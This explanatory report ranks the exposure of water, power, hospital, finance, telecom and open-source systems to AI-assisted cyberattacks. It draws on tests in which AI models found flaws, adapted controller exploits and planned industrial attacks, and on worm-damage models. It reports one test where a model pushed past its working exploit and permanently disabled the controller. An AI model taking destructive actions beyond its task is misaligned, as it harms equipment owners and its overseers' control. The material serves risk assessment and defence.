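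## Which critical systems are exposed

A critical system's exposure depends on the flaws in its software, who can reach it over a network, how long a repair takes, and how long staff can keep the service going by hand.

### How operational technology differs from office computers

Water plants, power stations and factories control their machinery with programmable logic controllers, small computers that read sensors and operate pumps, valves and alarms. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* compares them to a household thermostat, which reads the temperature and switches the heating on or off.

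Industrial and medical equipment often runs for 15 to 30 years, according to Truth in IT's summary of a webinar by the security company Forescout. The manufacturer may not last that long. Forescout's researchers examined a wireless access point whose manufacturer had gone out of business, leaving nobody to write fixes for it. They found seven flaws specific to the device, including an administrator's password that the owner cannot change.

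Even when a fix exists, restarting a controller mid-process risks immediate disruption, as David Sequino, head of the security company OmniTrust, explains in SC Media's *Unspecified threat actors targeting US water systems, CISA warns*. Industrial equipment can also react badly to unexpected network traffic, so even a failed attack may stop a machine.

Many controllers also don't check who sends them commands. The designers of older industrial protocols (the rules by which machines exchange commands) assumed that only the plant's own equipment would be on the network, so a controller may carry out any correctly formatted command. Infosecurity Magazine described a 2022 case in which anyone on the same network could restart certain Festo controllers without a password. An attacker who reaches such a machine needs no exploit in the usual sense, because the weakness is part of the design. The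 owner can address it only by replacing the equipment or blocking access to it.

This mattered less when the equipment had no outside connection. Operators have since linked much of it to modern networks, often through small converters. Forescout says these converters are common in substations, water plants, factories and hospitals. Its researchers found 22 new flaws in them, and thousands of the devices were reachable from the internet.

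Safety devices limit what an attacker can do. A relief valve opens under excess pressure and a fuse melts under excess current, whatever commands a computer sends. Safety systems that run on software give weaker protection, because an attacker may be able to reach them too. In 2017, intruders got into the emergency shutdown controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, although the only known result was an unplanned shutdown. According to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure*, CISA has described recent attacks on US controllers in which intruders disabled shutdown and alarm functions without the operators' knowledge.

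### Water

The United States has about 152,000 public drinking water systems. Many have small staffs, so one employee may watch distant pumps and tanks over a remote connection. Suppliers use similar connections to diagnose faults.

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers reached controllers connected directly to the internet at about 30 water systems in Minnesota and changed passwords and network addresses so that operators could no longer see or control their equipment. CISA counted more than 100 exposed water systems that attackers targeted that month, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. The attacks eventually reached 12 states, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that some operators had to suspend water service briefly or deal with sewage floods.

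Loss of pressure is dangerous because pressure keeps untreated groundwater from seeping into the pipes. Several utilities told customers to boil their water. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes a state memo saying that the attackers probably wanted to cause contamination this way, but officials had received no reports of contamination by the end of July. Two groups with links to Iran later claimed responsibility for the Minnesota attack, though the FBI's public notice did not name any attackers.

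The attackers did not need vulnerability research. Similar attacks on US controllers since March had relied on the manufacturers' own configuration software, as Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) explains. An August US advisory about attacks on Siemens controllers also concerned known weak settings rather than new flaws, according to Forkast. These cases support the view that attackers have easier ways in than new exploits. They are weaker evidence of what will happen once utilities take their controllers off the internet, as CISA has told them to do. An attacker would then have to get through a firewall or a remote-access product, so a new flaw in one of those would be worth more.

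Utilities may not have enough time to remove the exposed controllers. The attacks in Minnesota took hours. Harry Thomas, a founder of the security company Frenos, told SC Media that finding every exposed device, rebuilding remote access and checking each controller can take days or weeks.

The utilities switched off the control computers and sent people out to operate the equipment. This works well for a day or two, but a small staff cannot keep it up. If a utility has 20 remote sites, and each needs a half-hour visit, including the drive, every four hours, the visits take 60 hours of work a day. That would fill the shifts of seven or eight people, so a utility with five operators would have to leave some sites unwatched.

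### Power

Electricity companies connect power stations, substations, control rooms and, increasingly, thousands of solar, wind and battery sites. Repairs can require an outage, so operators schedule them for periods of low demand. The high-voltage grid has more protection than most water systems. Its operators are large companies with specialist staff, and they keep enough spare capacity to survive the sudden loss of a major plant or line. In North America they must also meet security standards, although many solar and wind sites are too small to be covered.

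Attackers have begun to target smaller energy sites. The industrial security company Dragos reported that a group it calls Electrum targeted heat and power plants and renewable energy management systems in Poland, according to SecurityBrief UK. Dragos describes this as a move beyond the main transmission network. Software that manages hundreds of wind farms may matter a great deal to a national grid, even though a single farm matters little.

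Power systems are still protected by how much attackers must learn about the machinery. In Ukraine in 2015, attackers spent months studying the distributors' networks. That protection may be weakening. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* says Dragos found attackers in 2025 mapping control loops, the processes by which sensor readings lead to changes in the machinery. In the attacks on US controllers, intruders also copied project files, which contain the instructions for a particular plant. A model good at reading unfamiliar code could probably help explain such a file, though the file does not record everything an experienced operator knows.

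Ukraine's distributors restored power within hours because staff could go to the substations and close the breakers. A company that has automated its substations and reduced its field staff would take longer. Physical damage would be much worse than a loss of control, since manufacturers build large transformers to order and a replacement can take more than a year. A blackout lasting days would also stop water pumps, phone masts and card payments once batteries and generator fuel ran out.

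### Tests of AI models on industrial equipment

Four tests give some idea of what models add to attacks on this kind of equipment. Three of them were run by security companies that sell protection against the danger they were measuring.

The largest search for flaws covered ten network stacks, the software that lets a device send and receive data. Industrial controllers, medical devices and network equipment all contain them. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left* (2026) describes how Forescout combined Claude models with ordinary scanning tools. The scanners looked for 32 suspicious patterns, AI agents checked whether an attacker could reach the code, and the system then tried to trigger each fault in running software. Researchers could step in at any point.

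This produced 312 candidate flaws after duplicates were removed, and people confirmed 99 of them as real. Of those, 66 were new, and Forescout rated about half of the new ones high or critical. The automated analysis took 10 hours and the checking took about 80. An earlier manual project took about nine months, but it covered 14 stacks rather than ten, and the 90 hours exclude the time Forescout spent building the system. The researchers also knew seven of the ten stacks well from the earlier project.

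Infosecurity Magazine quotes a cost of $2.58 per finding, which is the $935 cost of the code inspection divided by all 362 initial findings, including duplicates and false alarms. Forescout estimated that all use of the models cost $1,200 to $2,300, or about $12 to $23 per confirmed flaw. If the people who checked the results cost $100 an hour, their work would add about $80 per flaw. Almost any attacker could afford even the combined cost of about $100 per flaw.

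Forescout also measured how much the system missed. The system found only 33 of 82 known flaws, or 40%. If it caught the same share of the unknown ones, about 100 more remain in the ten stacks. The true number may be higher, because the researchers had based their scanning patterns on earlier discoveries, which should have made the known flaws easier to find. So people seem to have barely begun to clean up this software, unlike a well-searched browser or operating system, where repair has visibly reduced the number of flaws.

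It is still hard to turn a flaw in a controller into an attack. In September 2026, Forescout published a test in which a researcher and two Claude models adapted an existing exploit for one industrial controller to a similar controller from the same manufacturer. The final stage took eight and a half hours and cost $536 in AI charges. But the researcher repeatedly had to correct the models and steer them away from approaches that weren't working. Forescout concedes that the same person might have done the job faster and more cheaply alone.

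Once the exploit worked, the model produced two working variations in 12 minutes. It then tried to build something more ambitious and permanently disabled the controller. That would be a failure for a spy who wants to stay hidden, but it might be enough for a saboteur, particularly if the victim had no spare controller.

The test covered one known flaw on one device, so it didn't measure the model's ability to find new ones. It also used Claude Opus 4.6, which is far weaker than Mythos Preview at writing exploits. A newer model would probably need less help, but nobody has published a repeat of the experiment.

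Frenos tested planning instead of exploits. It gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a particular goal, as Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*. The company counted 2,520 attempts at a complete plan:

| Models | Share of attempts with a successful plan |
|---|---|
| Best three of the ten | about 90% |
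| Three others that Frenos considered leading models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best open-weight model from outside the US | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos did not name the models. The wide gap between leading models is surprising and may reflect something other than skill, such as some models refusing more readily. Thomas said the setup was simple and that better tools would have raised the scores.

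An attacker still has to turn a plan into a working attack. One step might be to run code on a certain controller, which could involve everything that Forescout's researcher and the models struggled with for days. The Minnesota attackers, however, did not need to run their own code. A good plan would be most useful to attackers like them, who can already reach the equipment and lack only an understanding of it.

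Cooling Tower is the simulated industrial range that Mythos Preview finished for the UK's AI Security Institute. Tech Jack Solutions reports in *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* that the model succeeded in about 3 of 10 attempts, but cautions that it had not confirmed the figures. This is the only one of the four tests that a government body ran, and the only one in which a model had to carry out an attack from start to finish. But a simulation leaves out much of what protects a real plant, including relief valves, worn equipment that doesn't behave as its manual describes, and operators who notice when a pump sounds wrong.

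### Hospitals

A modern hospital's network connects patient records, laboratories, scanners, medicine cabinets and the building's heating and ventilation. Staff often cannot fix a software flaw in a medical device until the manufacturer has tested an update on that exact model, and then they have to find a time when no patient needs the machine.

Forescout's 2026 survey found that 35% of Windows systems in health care were outdated, according to Help Net Security's *The devices winning the race to get hacked in 2026* (2026). The share rose after Microsoft ended support for Windows 10. Forescout ranks medicine dispensing systems as the riskiest medical devices, followed by medical image printers. These are a vendor's rankings, and a risky device does not necessarily give an attacker a way to harm a patient.

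When their computer systems fail, hospitals can use paper records and telephones, and send patients elsewhere. Doctors can treat most emergencies this way for a while, but more slowly and with more mistakes. Sending patients away works only if nearby hospitals have room and are not disrupted too. In June 2024, a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals, led them to postpone more than 10,000 outpatient appointments. One of the hospital trusts later confirmed that a patient had died during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of the contributing factors.

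The Synnovis attack did not affect most of the hospitals' own computers. Like the attack on Change Healthcare, which stopped payments across the US, it shows that hospitals are also exposed through suppliers whose security they cannot control.

### Finance

Banks, card networks and exchanges send each other messages all day, and central banks run the systems that settle large payments between these institutions. Many banks keep customers' accounts on old core systems connected to hundreds of other programs. A change to one part can break another, so staff test updates at length and often install them at weekends.

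Forescout rates financial services devices as the riskiest of any sector, with an average score more than three times that of retail. The share of financial devices using Telnet, an old protocol that sends passwords unencrypted, rose from 3% to 12%. Outdated Windows systems were less common in financial services, at 29%, than in hospitals.

Banks employ many more security staff to watch their systems than hospitals or water utilities do, a difference that a count of weak devices leaves out. UK rules that took full effect in March 2025 also require banks to decide how long each important service can be down before customers suffer intolerable harm, and to show that they can recover within that time. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires selected firms to pay testers to attack their live systems as real intruders would.

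The financial system can handle short interruptions reasonably well. People can pay in cash or with another bank's card, and banks can settle many payments a day late. Several days without wages or card payments would be much harder on households with no savings. Corrupted records could do more harm than an outage, because a bank that doesn't notice the corruption may copy it into its backups and then have to work out who owns what.

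### Communications

A telephone or internet company cannot take its main equipment off the internet, because that equipment carries the traffic. Forescout found an average of 32 known flaws per router or switch. Large operators can often repair one router while traffic takes another path, so they need fewer shutdowns than a factory does. Equipment in homes and small offices is harder to repair, because there may be no one responsible for it.

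Dragos attributes a destructive attack on eight Ukrainian internet providers in 2025 to Electrum, the group that also targeted Polish energy sites. The most severe recent case was in December 2023, when attackers wiped thousands of machines at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and left about 24 million customers without service for up to several days. Many switched to a rival network, which is the main fallback in communications and works as long as the attack affects only one company.

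A telecom outage stops emergency calls as well as ordinary ones. Many water and power companies also use mobile or internet links to monitor remote equipment, so during an outage they would have to send staff to check it, and those staff could not phone in.

### Shared open-source software

Critical systems in every sector run on open-source software. Models find flaws best when they can read the source code, and open-source code is public. In Forescout's search, products without source code cost about six times as much to inspect and took twice as long. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, describes an automated system that finds and validates flaws in open-source programs. Unit 42 wants to report the flaws, but an attacker could build a similar system.

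Repair is slow because small teams write the fixes, as with PHP, and companies then have to find every product that contains the code, as with Java. Controllers add another delay. After a network stack's developers fix a flaw, the controller's manufacturer has to add the fix to its product, and the plant has to find a time to install it. Siemens has identified three lines of building controllers affected by the flaws in Forescout's latest findings. Other manufacturers were still checking their products in November.

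People can't do an encryption library's work by hand, but operators can block the traffic that triggers a flaw, turn off the affected feature or take the system offline, as many governments did during the PHP emergency. The effect of an interruption depends on what the software was running, since the same flaw might shut down a hobby website or a hospital's appointment system.

### Organisations with few security staff

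All these sectors contain organisations that could not respond quickly to a new flaw even with a perfect warning. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone call them trailing-edge organisations. They argue that most discussion of attackers and defenders assumes defenders will spend more as the threat grows, which is true of large technology companies but false of many others. They cite a 2025 UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and only 40% used a second check at login.

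Even the 32% may be too slow, since by Rapid7's count most exploitation starts within a week of disclosure.

Even large companies can be slow to fix known flaws. Equifax, a US credit reporting company, had an IT department, regular audits and an executive in charge of security. In March 2017 it received a warning about a critical flaw and repaired most of its systems within days, but missed one old application. Attackers used it to steal records on about 148 million Americans, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. The company had not set up automatic patching or made a proper list of its computers, although an audit had recommended both years earlier.

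Murphy and Stone think such organisations have survived mainly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. An attack for profit makes sense if

chance of payment × size of payment > cost of the attack

A hypothetical clinic with a 5% chance of paying a $40,000 ransom is worth an average of $2,000 to a gang. If getting in costs $500 and the rest of the attack takes $3,000 of skilled labour, the gang will leave the clinic alone. Even if an AI model makes entry free, the remaining work still costs more than the clinic is worth. But if entry still costs $500 and AI agents cut the cost of the later work by 90%, the total falls to $800 and the clinic becomes a profitable target.

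For small organisations, AI's skill at finding flaws may matter less than its ability to complete an attack without supervision. This reasoning assumes the attacker wants money, so it does not apply to a government that wants disruption. CISA said the attackers in July were targeting water utilities of every size, and a small town's utility had nothing they could have sold.

Murphy and Stone published their argument in August 2025, before any of the tests above, and the later spread of tools such as ARTEX fits it well. But they may underrate outside help. A clinic that rents its email and records systems from a large cloud company gets that company's fixes automatically. In August 2026, the White House started Project Watershed 250, which sends private security experts to help water utilities. Even so, 1,000 teams each securing one water system a week would need almost three years to reach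 all 152,000, although many of the smallest systems have little equipment to secure.

### Ranking the sectors

In the ranking below, exposure means how easily an attacker with current AI tools could reach an unpatched weakness. Consequence means the harm from losing the service across a region for several days, after staff have done what they can by hand. No survey measures every sector on one scale, so the ratings in both columns are judgements.

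| Sector | Exposure | Consequence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared open-source software | 1 | Depends on its use | Anyone can search the code, and almost everyone runs it |
| Water | 2 | 2 | Small staffs and exposed controllers; short manual fallback |
| Hospitals | 3 | 3 | Old devices and many suppliers; delays can kill |
| Communications | 4 | 4 | Always reachable, but with skilled staff and rival networks |
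| Power | 5 | 1 | Better protected, but everything else needs it |
| Finance | 6 | 5 | Close supervision; cash and late settlement help at first |

The two rankings differ most for power. A long blackout is the scenario that worries people most, but it is among the hardest for an attacker to cause. Water ranks high in both, although a single attack usually affects one town, and the 100 or so systems that attackers targeted in July recovered without a known death.

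Finance's place in this ranking is the least certain. Forescout's device scores would put it first for exposure, but it is ranked last here on the assumption that staff and supervision make up for weak devices. They sometimes do not, as the Equifax breach showed. Hospitals and communications could also swap places in the ranking by consequence in a country where most emergency care depends on mobile phones.

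### Tests that would change the ranking

For water and power, the main doubt is whether finding new flaws would help attackers much, since so many controllers already accept commands from anyone who can reach them. Researchers could test this by building a small plant from real equipment, with its relief valves and other safety devices in place, and keeping it off the internet as CISA recommends. Every team would get an AI model, but some could use only ordinary commands and stolen passwords, while others could also search for new flaws. If both groups stopped the plant about equally often, securing remote access would do more to protect these sectors than fixing flaws faster. If only the second group succeeded, exposure in these sectors would rise with each new model.

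Researchers should also repeat Forescout's controller test with a newer model, on perhaps ten different devices, and compare the results with those of a specialist working without AI. The most important measurement would be the hours of human help each device needs. If the tenth device needed as much help as the first, attacks on controllers would still require skilled work on each device, but if it needed almost none, an attacker could target a whole range of products, including those whose makers no longer exist.

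Manual fallback is easier to test and requires no AI. A utility or hospital could switch off its control or records system for a planned week, ready to restart it if anyone was in danger, and record when staff began to fall behind. A water utility that lasted the week would belong lower in the consequence column than one that struggled on the second day. For finance, regulators could compare each bank's device score with the results of their simulated attacks on it. If testers broke into the worst-scoring banks no more often than the others, the scores would be a poor reason to move finance up.

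## How much damage one flaw can do

The attackers who disrupted American water utilities in July 2026 got in through controllers that each utility had left exposed. A flaw in a product that thousands of organisations use could let an attacker disrupt all of them in a day. Better vulnerability research could therefore lead to a catastrophe, or only to more of the theft and extortion that organisations already suffer.

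### Correlated failure

Correlated failure means many systems fail at once because they share the same component or supplier. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance of losing its computers on a given day. If the failures are independent, an average of one hospital is down each day, and the chance that ten or more are down on the same day is less than one in ten million. If all 100 depend on one program and fail only when it fails, the average is still one hospital a day, but all 100 are down on one day in a hundred. On that day, none of them can take the others' patients.

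A flaw in a shared component, such as an operating system or a library like OpenSSL, can affect many systems at once. A failure at a shared supplier can also disrupt customers whose own software is sound, as when Change Healthcare stopped processing payments. Failures also spread between services that depend on each other. For example, a long blackout stops water pumps and phone masts. *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), adds that shared software and common AI models can connect systems that have no physical link. If several power companies relied on the same AI assistant, a bad update could mislead all their operators on the same day.

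### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017 WannaCry, a worm (a self-spreading program), began encrypting files around the world and demanding a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It used EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed for spying and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked in April. EternalBlue attacked a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files within an organisation, so the worm could spread without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw in March.

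The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), by the body that audits UK government spending, reports that the worm disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run National Health Service (NHS) hospitals and other services in England. It locked only 34 of them out of their devices. The other 46 shut down their own systems as a precaution, lost access to records they shared with an infected trust, or disconnected from the network that links NHS sites. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

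Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The NHS recorded 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that about 19,000 were cancelled in total. At least 139 patients had an urgent referral for possible cancer cancelled. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient, although nobody counted the diverted ambulances. Many trusts had lost their email, so staff coordinated through WhatsApp on their own phones. NHS England ended its emergency response after a week.

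Most of the infected machines ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported, and the NHS's technology agency had sent out two alerts about the fix. Properly managed firewalls would have protected even unpatched machines. Some scanners ran a built-in, older version of Windows that only the manufacturer could update, so hospitals had to isolate them to protect them.

A security researcher stopped most of the damage that same evening by registering a web address for a small fee. The worm checked whether that address existed before it encrypted anything, and went no further if it did.

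### NotPetya

NotPetya followed on 27 June. Attackers whom Western governments have identified as Russian military intelligence broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and used its updates to deliver malware to its customers. Inside each network, NotPetya spread using two leaked exploits, one of them EternalBlue, and passwords it found in the memory of infected machines. It could therefore use a password from an unpatched computer to infect a patched one. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no way to recover their files.

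The worm reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices. The shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in Ukraine and lost almost its entire network. It could rebuild partly because one server in Ghana, which held a copy of essential network records, had been offline during a power cut. Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days.

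*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates that NotPetya cost roughly $10 billion and WannaCry $1–4 billion. The NotPetya estimate relies mainly on a study that added up $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies. The study then compared those companies' customers and suppliers with similar firms and found that the customers had lost another $7.3 billion in revenue. The revenue figure may overstate the damage to society, because competitors probably picked up some of the sales, but the study left out Ukrainian companies, which had most of the infections.

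The two worms exploited a flaw that already had a fix. If a worm exploited a zero-day instead, every machine with the flaw would be unpatched, including those of the most careful owners.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's security program runs in the most privileged part of Windows so that it can watch for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent its customers a routine file describing new threats. The file referred to 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20, so it tried to read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

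CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, by which time about 8.5 million machines had crashed, according to Microsoft. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but large organisations owned a disproportionate share of them. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The fix was to delete one file, but on many machines somebody had to do this by hand, and encrypted disks also needed a recovery key. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its customers' Windows machines were back online by 29 July. Parametrix, which analyses outages for insurers, estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

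The update disabled about 37 times as many machines as WannaCry infected, even though no attacker was involved. It shows how quickly a trusted supplier can stop its customers' computers, and an attacker who took over such a supplier could do the same on purpose. The damage per machine was much smaller than with NotPetya, though. Dividing Parametrix's figure by 8.5 million machines gives about $640 per machine, which is too low because the figure leaves out smaller companies and other countries. GovAI's figure for NotPetya is about $17,000 per machine. Even if the update's true cost were five times higher, or about $3,200 per machine, destroying data would still have cost far more than a crash that left it intact.

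### GovAI's model of AI-assisted worms

Halstead and Righetti wanted to know how much more damage worms would do if AI could write the exploits for them. They concentrated on what they call elite exploits, which meet four conditions:

- They need no action by the victim.
- They let the attacker run any code over a network.
- They give at least an administrator's rights.
- They work on more than 10 million systems.

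EternalBlue met all four conditions. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on it, at an estimated cost of $100,000 to $1 million. North Korea and Russia had used it in worms within about two months of the leak. For Halstead and Righetti, who made the cost estimate, this is the main evidence that developing the exploit is harder than building the rest of a worm.

The model divides attackers into five classes. For each class i, it multiplies the chance that an attacker in the class is capable of launching a damaging worm within a year by the chance that at least one of them is willing. The result is pᵢ, the chance of an attack from that class. The expected damage from the year's first major worm is then

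[1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × D

where D is the damage from one attack. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. If that were 20% and an attack cost $10 billion, the expected damage would be $2 billion a year. The model stops at the first attack because a major worm might frighten organisations into better security or inspire imitators.

The model's inputs came partly from a survey that GovAI ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants read a 16-page briefing that left out the authors' estimates. Eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) answered in mid-2025, and four experts and 13 superforecasters answered a second round that winter. The table shows the second round's median estimates and the authors' own estimates of the chance that an attacker could do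 each part of the work within a year if AI did not improve further.

| Attacker | Elite exploit: authors | Elite exploit: experts | Elite exploit: superforecasters | Rest of the worm: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Professional working alone | 0.1% | 0% | 0.5% | 8% |
| Team of 10 | 6% | 1% | 25% | 33% |
| State team of 100 | 33% | 27% | 70% | 100% |
| State team of 1,000 | 95% | 94% | 95% | 100% |

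GovAI then estimated that expected damage would rise by $1–10 billion a year if AI enabled a quarter of the lone professionals to write elite exploits with three months' work. The scenario assumes that they use an AI model that anyone can download and that has no safeguards. The top of each 90% range around GovAI's estimates is 10 to 100 times the bottom.

Among participants, the median expert's estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 rose about 3.5-fold, to 41%. The median superforecaster's estimate tripled to 15%. Estimates of total annual damage from all worms rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion among experts, and from $10 billion to $33 billion among superforecasters.

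The dollar totals are hard to believe. GovAI counts only two worms since 2009 that destroyed data and cost over $1 billion, an average of roughly $1 billion in damage a year. The participants' estimates without AI were at least ten times that, and Halstead and Righetti themselves call them implausible. The estimates of how much AI would multiply the damage deserve somewhat more weight, because someone who overestimates the present danger may still judge sensibly how much one new ability would add to it. But the experts' multiple comes from eight people whom GovAI chose partly because they were available.

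The formula may also understate the danger from small attackers, because it assumes that either everyone in a class can build a worm or no one can. Suppose a quarter of lone professionals can write the exploit and 8% of those can do the rest of the work, so 2% of the class can build a worm. If 20 professionals are willing to release one, and their abilities are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 33%. Under the all-or-nothing assumption, it is 2%. GovAI's participants thought there were 10,000 to 100,000 such professionals, and Halstead and Righetti concede that the model should perhaps have included their number separately.

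The imagined AI did not yet exist in mid-2026. The best exploit Anthropic reported from Mythos Preview took full control of a machine over the network without any action by its owner, but it worked only on FreeBSD, an operating system that few servers use. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, and open-weight models were still much weaker at writing exploits. When GovAI first asked, the median superforecaster expected the capability in 2030 and the median expert in 2032. GovAI now considers those dates conservative.

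A different kind of worm might not need an elite exploit. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, 2026) describes one that uses an AI model to study each target and work out an attack on the spot. The researchers confined it to an isolated virtual network, according to Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. GovAI's model leaves out worms that change themselves after release. A worm that could combine ordinary flaws and weak passwords would have more ways to enter a system than WannaCry had, and a single fix would not stop it. But it would need somewhere to run its AI model, which would probably make it slower and easier to notice than a small program like WannaCry.

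### A cyberattack on one large bank

A failure can also spread when expected payments don't arrive. In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) used records of real payments between banks to model an attack that leaves one bank able to receive payments but not send them.

Banks fund much of what they pay out each day with money they receive from other banks. Suppose a bank starts the day with $10 billion in reserves and expects to receive $50 billion and send $50 billion. If a fifth of the incoming money was due from the bank under attack, which can't send payments, the first bank receives $10 billion less than planned. It can still make all its payments, but its reserves are gone by evening, while money builds up at the bank under attack.

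The study found that stopping any one of the five most active US banks would leave, on average, 38% of the rest of the network with unusually low reserves. This assumes that the other banks keep paying as normal. If they grew nervous and held money back, the missed payments could exceed two and a half times the country's daily economic output. An attack could also do serious damage if it began at banks with less than $10 billion in assets, or if it came through technology suppliers that many banks share.

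Missed payments are different from lost output, because many are for trades in existing assets or could go through a day late. The Federal Reserve can also lend to banks that run short, if it understands the problem quickly and its own systems still work. The study does not estimate how likely such an attack is, or how much a better supply of software flaws would help an attacker. It does show that a bank with perfect security can be in trouble the same day another bank is attacked.

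### More of the usual losses

AI could do enormous damage through many smaller attacks rather than one large one. Suppose, using invented figures, that extortion gangs carry out 20,000 attacks a year at an average cost of $500,000. If AI doubled the number of attacks, the additional $10 billion would equal the damage of a NotPetya attack every year. A country could bear this more easily than the same loss in a single day, because each victim would still have working hospitals, banks and repair companies nearby.

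*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models losses of this kind, including those from ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. It breaks the risk into factors such as the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes per year, and the chance of success at each stage. Experts at a workshop pointed out that the hardest part of joining a ransomware gang is being accepted. One gang, LockBit, demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Some participants expected newcomers to work alone with old, freely available ransomware, but others doubted that victims would take an unknown name seriously. Most of AI's effect may therefore come from existing criminals making more attempts.

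Such models depend on people's estimates of things that nobody has measured. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes one check on these estimates. The researchers replaced three of their estimates with false ones, rewrote the reasoning to match, and asked an expert to review the whole scenario. In all three cases, the expert's comments leaned towards the original figure. This is mildly encouraging, but the check involved only one expert, who knew that some values might be false. It also shows only that the expert agreed with the researchers, and they could both be wrong about real attacks.

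### From these cases to a national catastrophe

All three events cost about $1 billion or more, the loss threshold for catastrophic risk in California's law, but none came near the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Each one stopped for a different reason.

| Event | What limited the damage | What could have made it worse |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | A web address that switched it off within hours | No switch, or a flaw without a fix |
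| NotPetya | Entry mainly through Ukrainian software | Spreading between networks as well as inside them |
| CrowdStrike update | Withdrawal after 78 minutes, with data intact | An attacker who also erased the disks |

Before the researcher stopped it, WannaCry had infected about 230,000 machines and was doubling roughly every 1.2 hours. At that pace, it would have reached all of the roughly 400 million computers with the flaw in another 13 hours if none had been patched. Multiplying 400 million by the cost per machine gives almost $4 trillion. Halstead and Righetti reject that figure because a worm slows down as it runs out of new machines to infect and as people start to unplug their computers. Costs also don't rise in proportion to infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work, so losing the rest adds less to the cost.

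They give more weight to scenarios that the insurance market Lloyd's published in 2019, in which a worm encrypts between 30 million and 73 million computers and costs the world $85–193 billion. From these they take $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a worm today. That is somewhat more than the roughly $125 billion that Hurricane Katrina cost the United States in 2005, although a global worm would spread its damage over many countries. It would be a disaster, but a rich country could probably recover from it.

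The estimate covers only money, not deaths in hospitals, and it more or less assumes that the people who restore computers can keep up. CrowdStrike's customers came close to testing that assumption when 8.5 million machines needed repair. At 15 minutes each, the repairs would take about 2.1 million hours, which 100,000 technicians could finish in under three days. Wiped computers take longer. If rebuilding one took two hours, the 30 million computers in Lloyd's mildest scenario would occupy the same technicians for 75 days, and two such worms at once would occupy them for 150. Large companies can rebuild many machines automatically, which would shorten this a great deal. But a small water company usually depends on a contractor, who would have hundreds of other customers calling.

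A delay that long could cause physical harm as well as economic loss. The manual work that hospitals and power companies fall back on relies on phones, fuel deliveries and suppliers that also use computers. A national catastrophe is therefore most plausible if several sectors fail together and stay down longer than their manual methods can last. None of the three events caused such a failure, and neither the GovAI model nor the bank study gives a probability for one.

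Past losses are a poor guide to how likely such an event is. Two major worms in 17 years could reflect a true average of one every 70 years or one every two to three. The average loss is even less certain, because one enormous event can outweigh all the others. A 1% yearly chance of a $150 billion worm would add $1.5 billion a year to expected losses, which is more than the historical average. Even with that risk, 17 years could easily pass without such a worm.

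Past attacks may understate the danger because luck limited the damage. WannaCry had an off switch that its makers didn't need to include, both worms used a flaw that already had a published fix, and Maersk's surviving records were saved by a power cut. But defenses have also improved since then, so the same flaw might do less damage today. WannaCry infected no known user of Windows 10, which was already on sale in 2017, and modern security tools can detect a machine that suddenly contacts thousands of others. An attacker today would probably need a chain of three or four exploits to match what EternalBlue did alone. Some older damage figures are also little better than guesses. For SoBig, a worm from 2003, estimates given at a single congressional hearing ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

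### Measurements that would narrow the estimates

Better records of ordinary outages would help most and would be fairly cheap. Two estimates of WannaCry's cost to the NHS, one of its best-documented victims, are £5.9 million and £92 million. After every large incident, regulators could require organisations to report how many machines failed, how long each service was down, how many hours staff spent on repairs and how much lost business they later recovered. GovAI's upper limit would be too high if costs per machine fell steeply as outages grew, and too low if those costs rose once outages lasted more than a few days.

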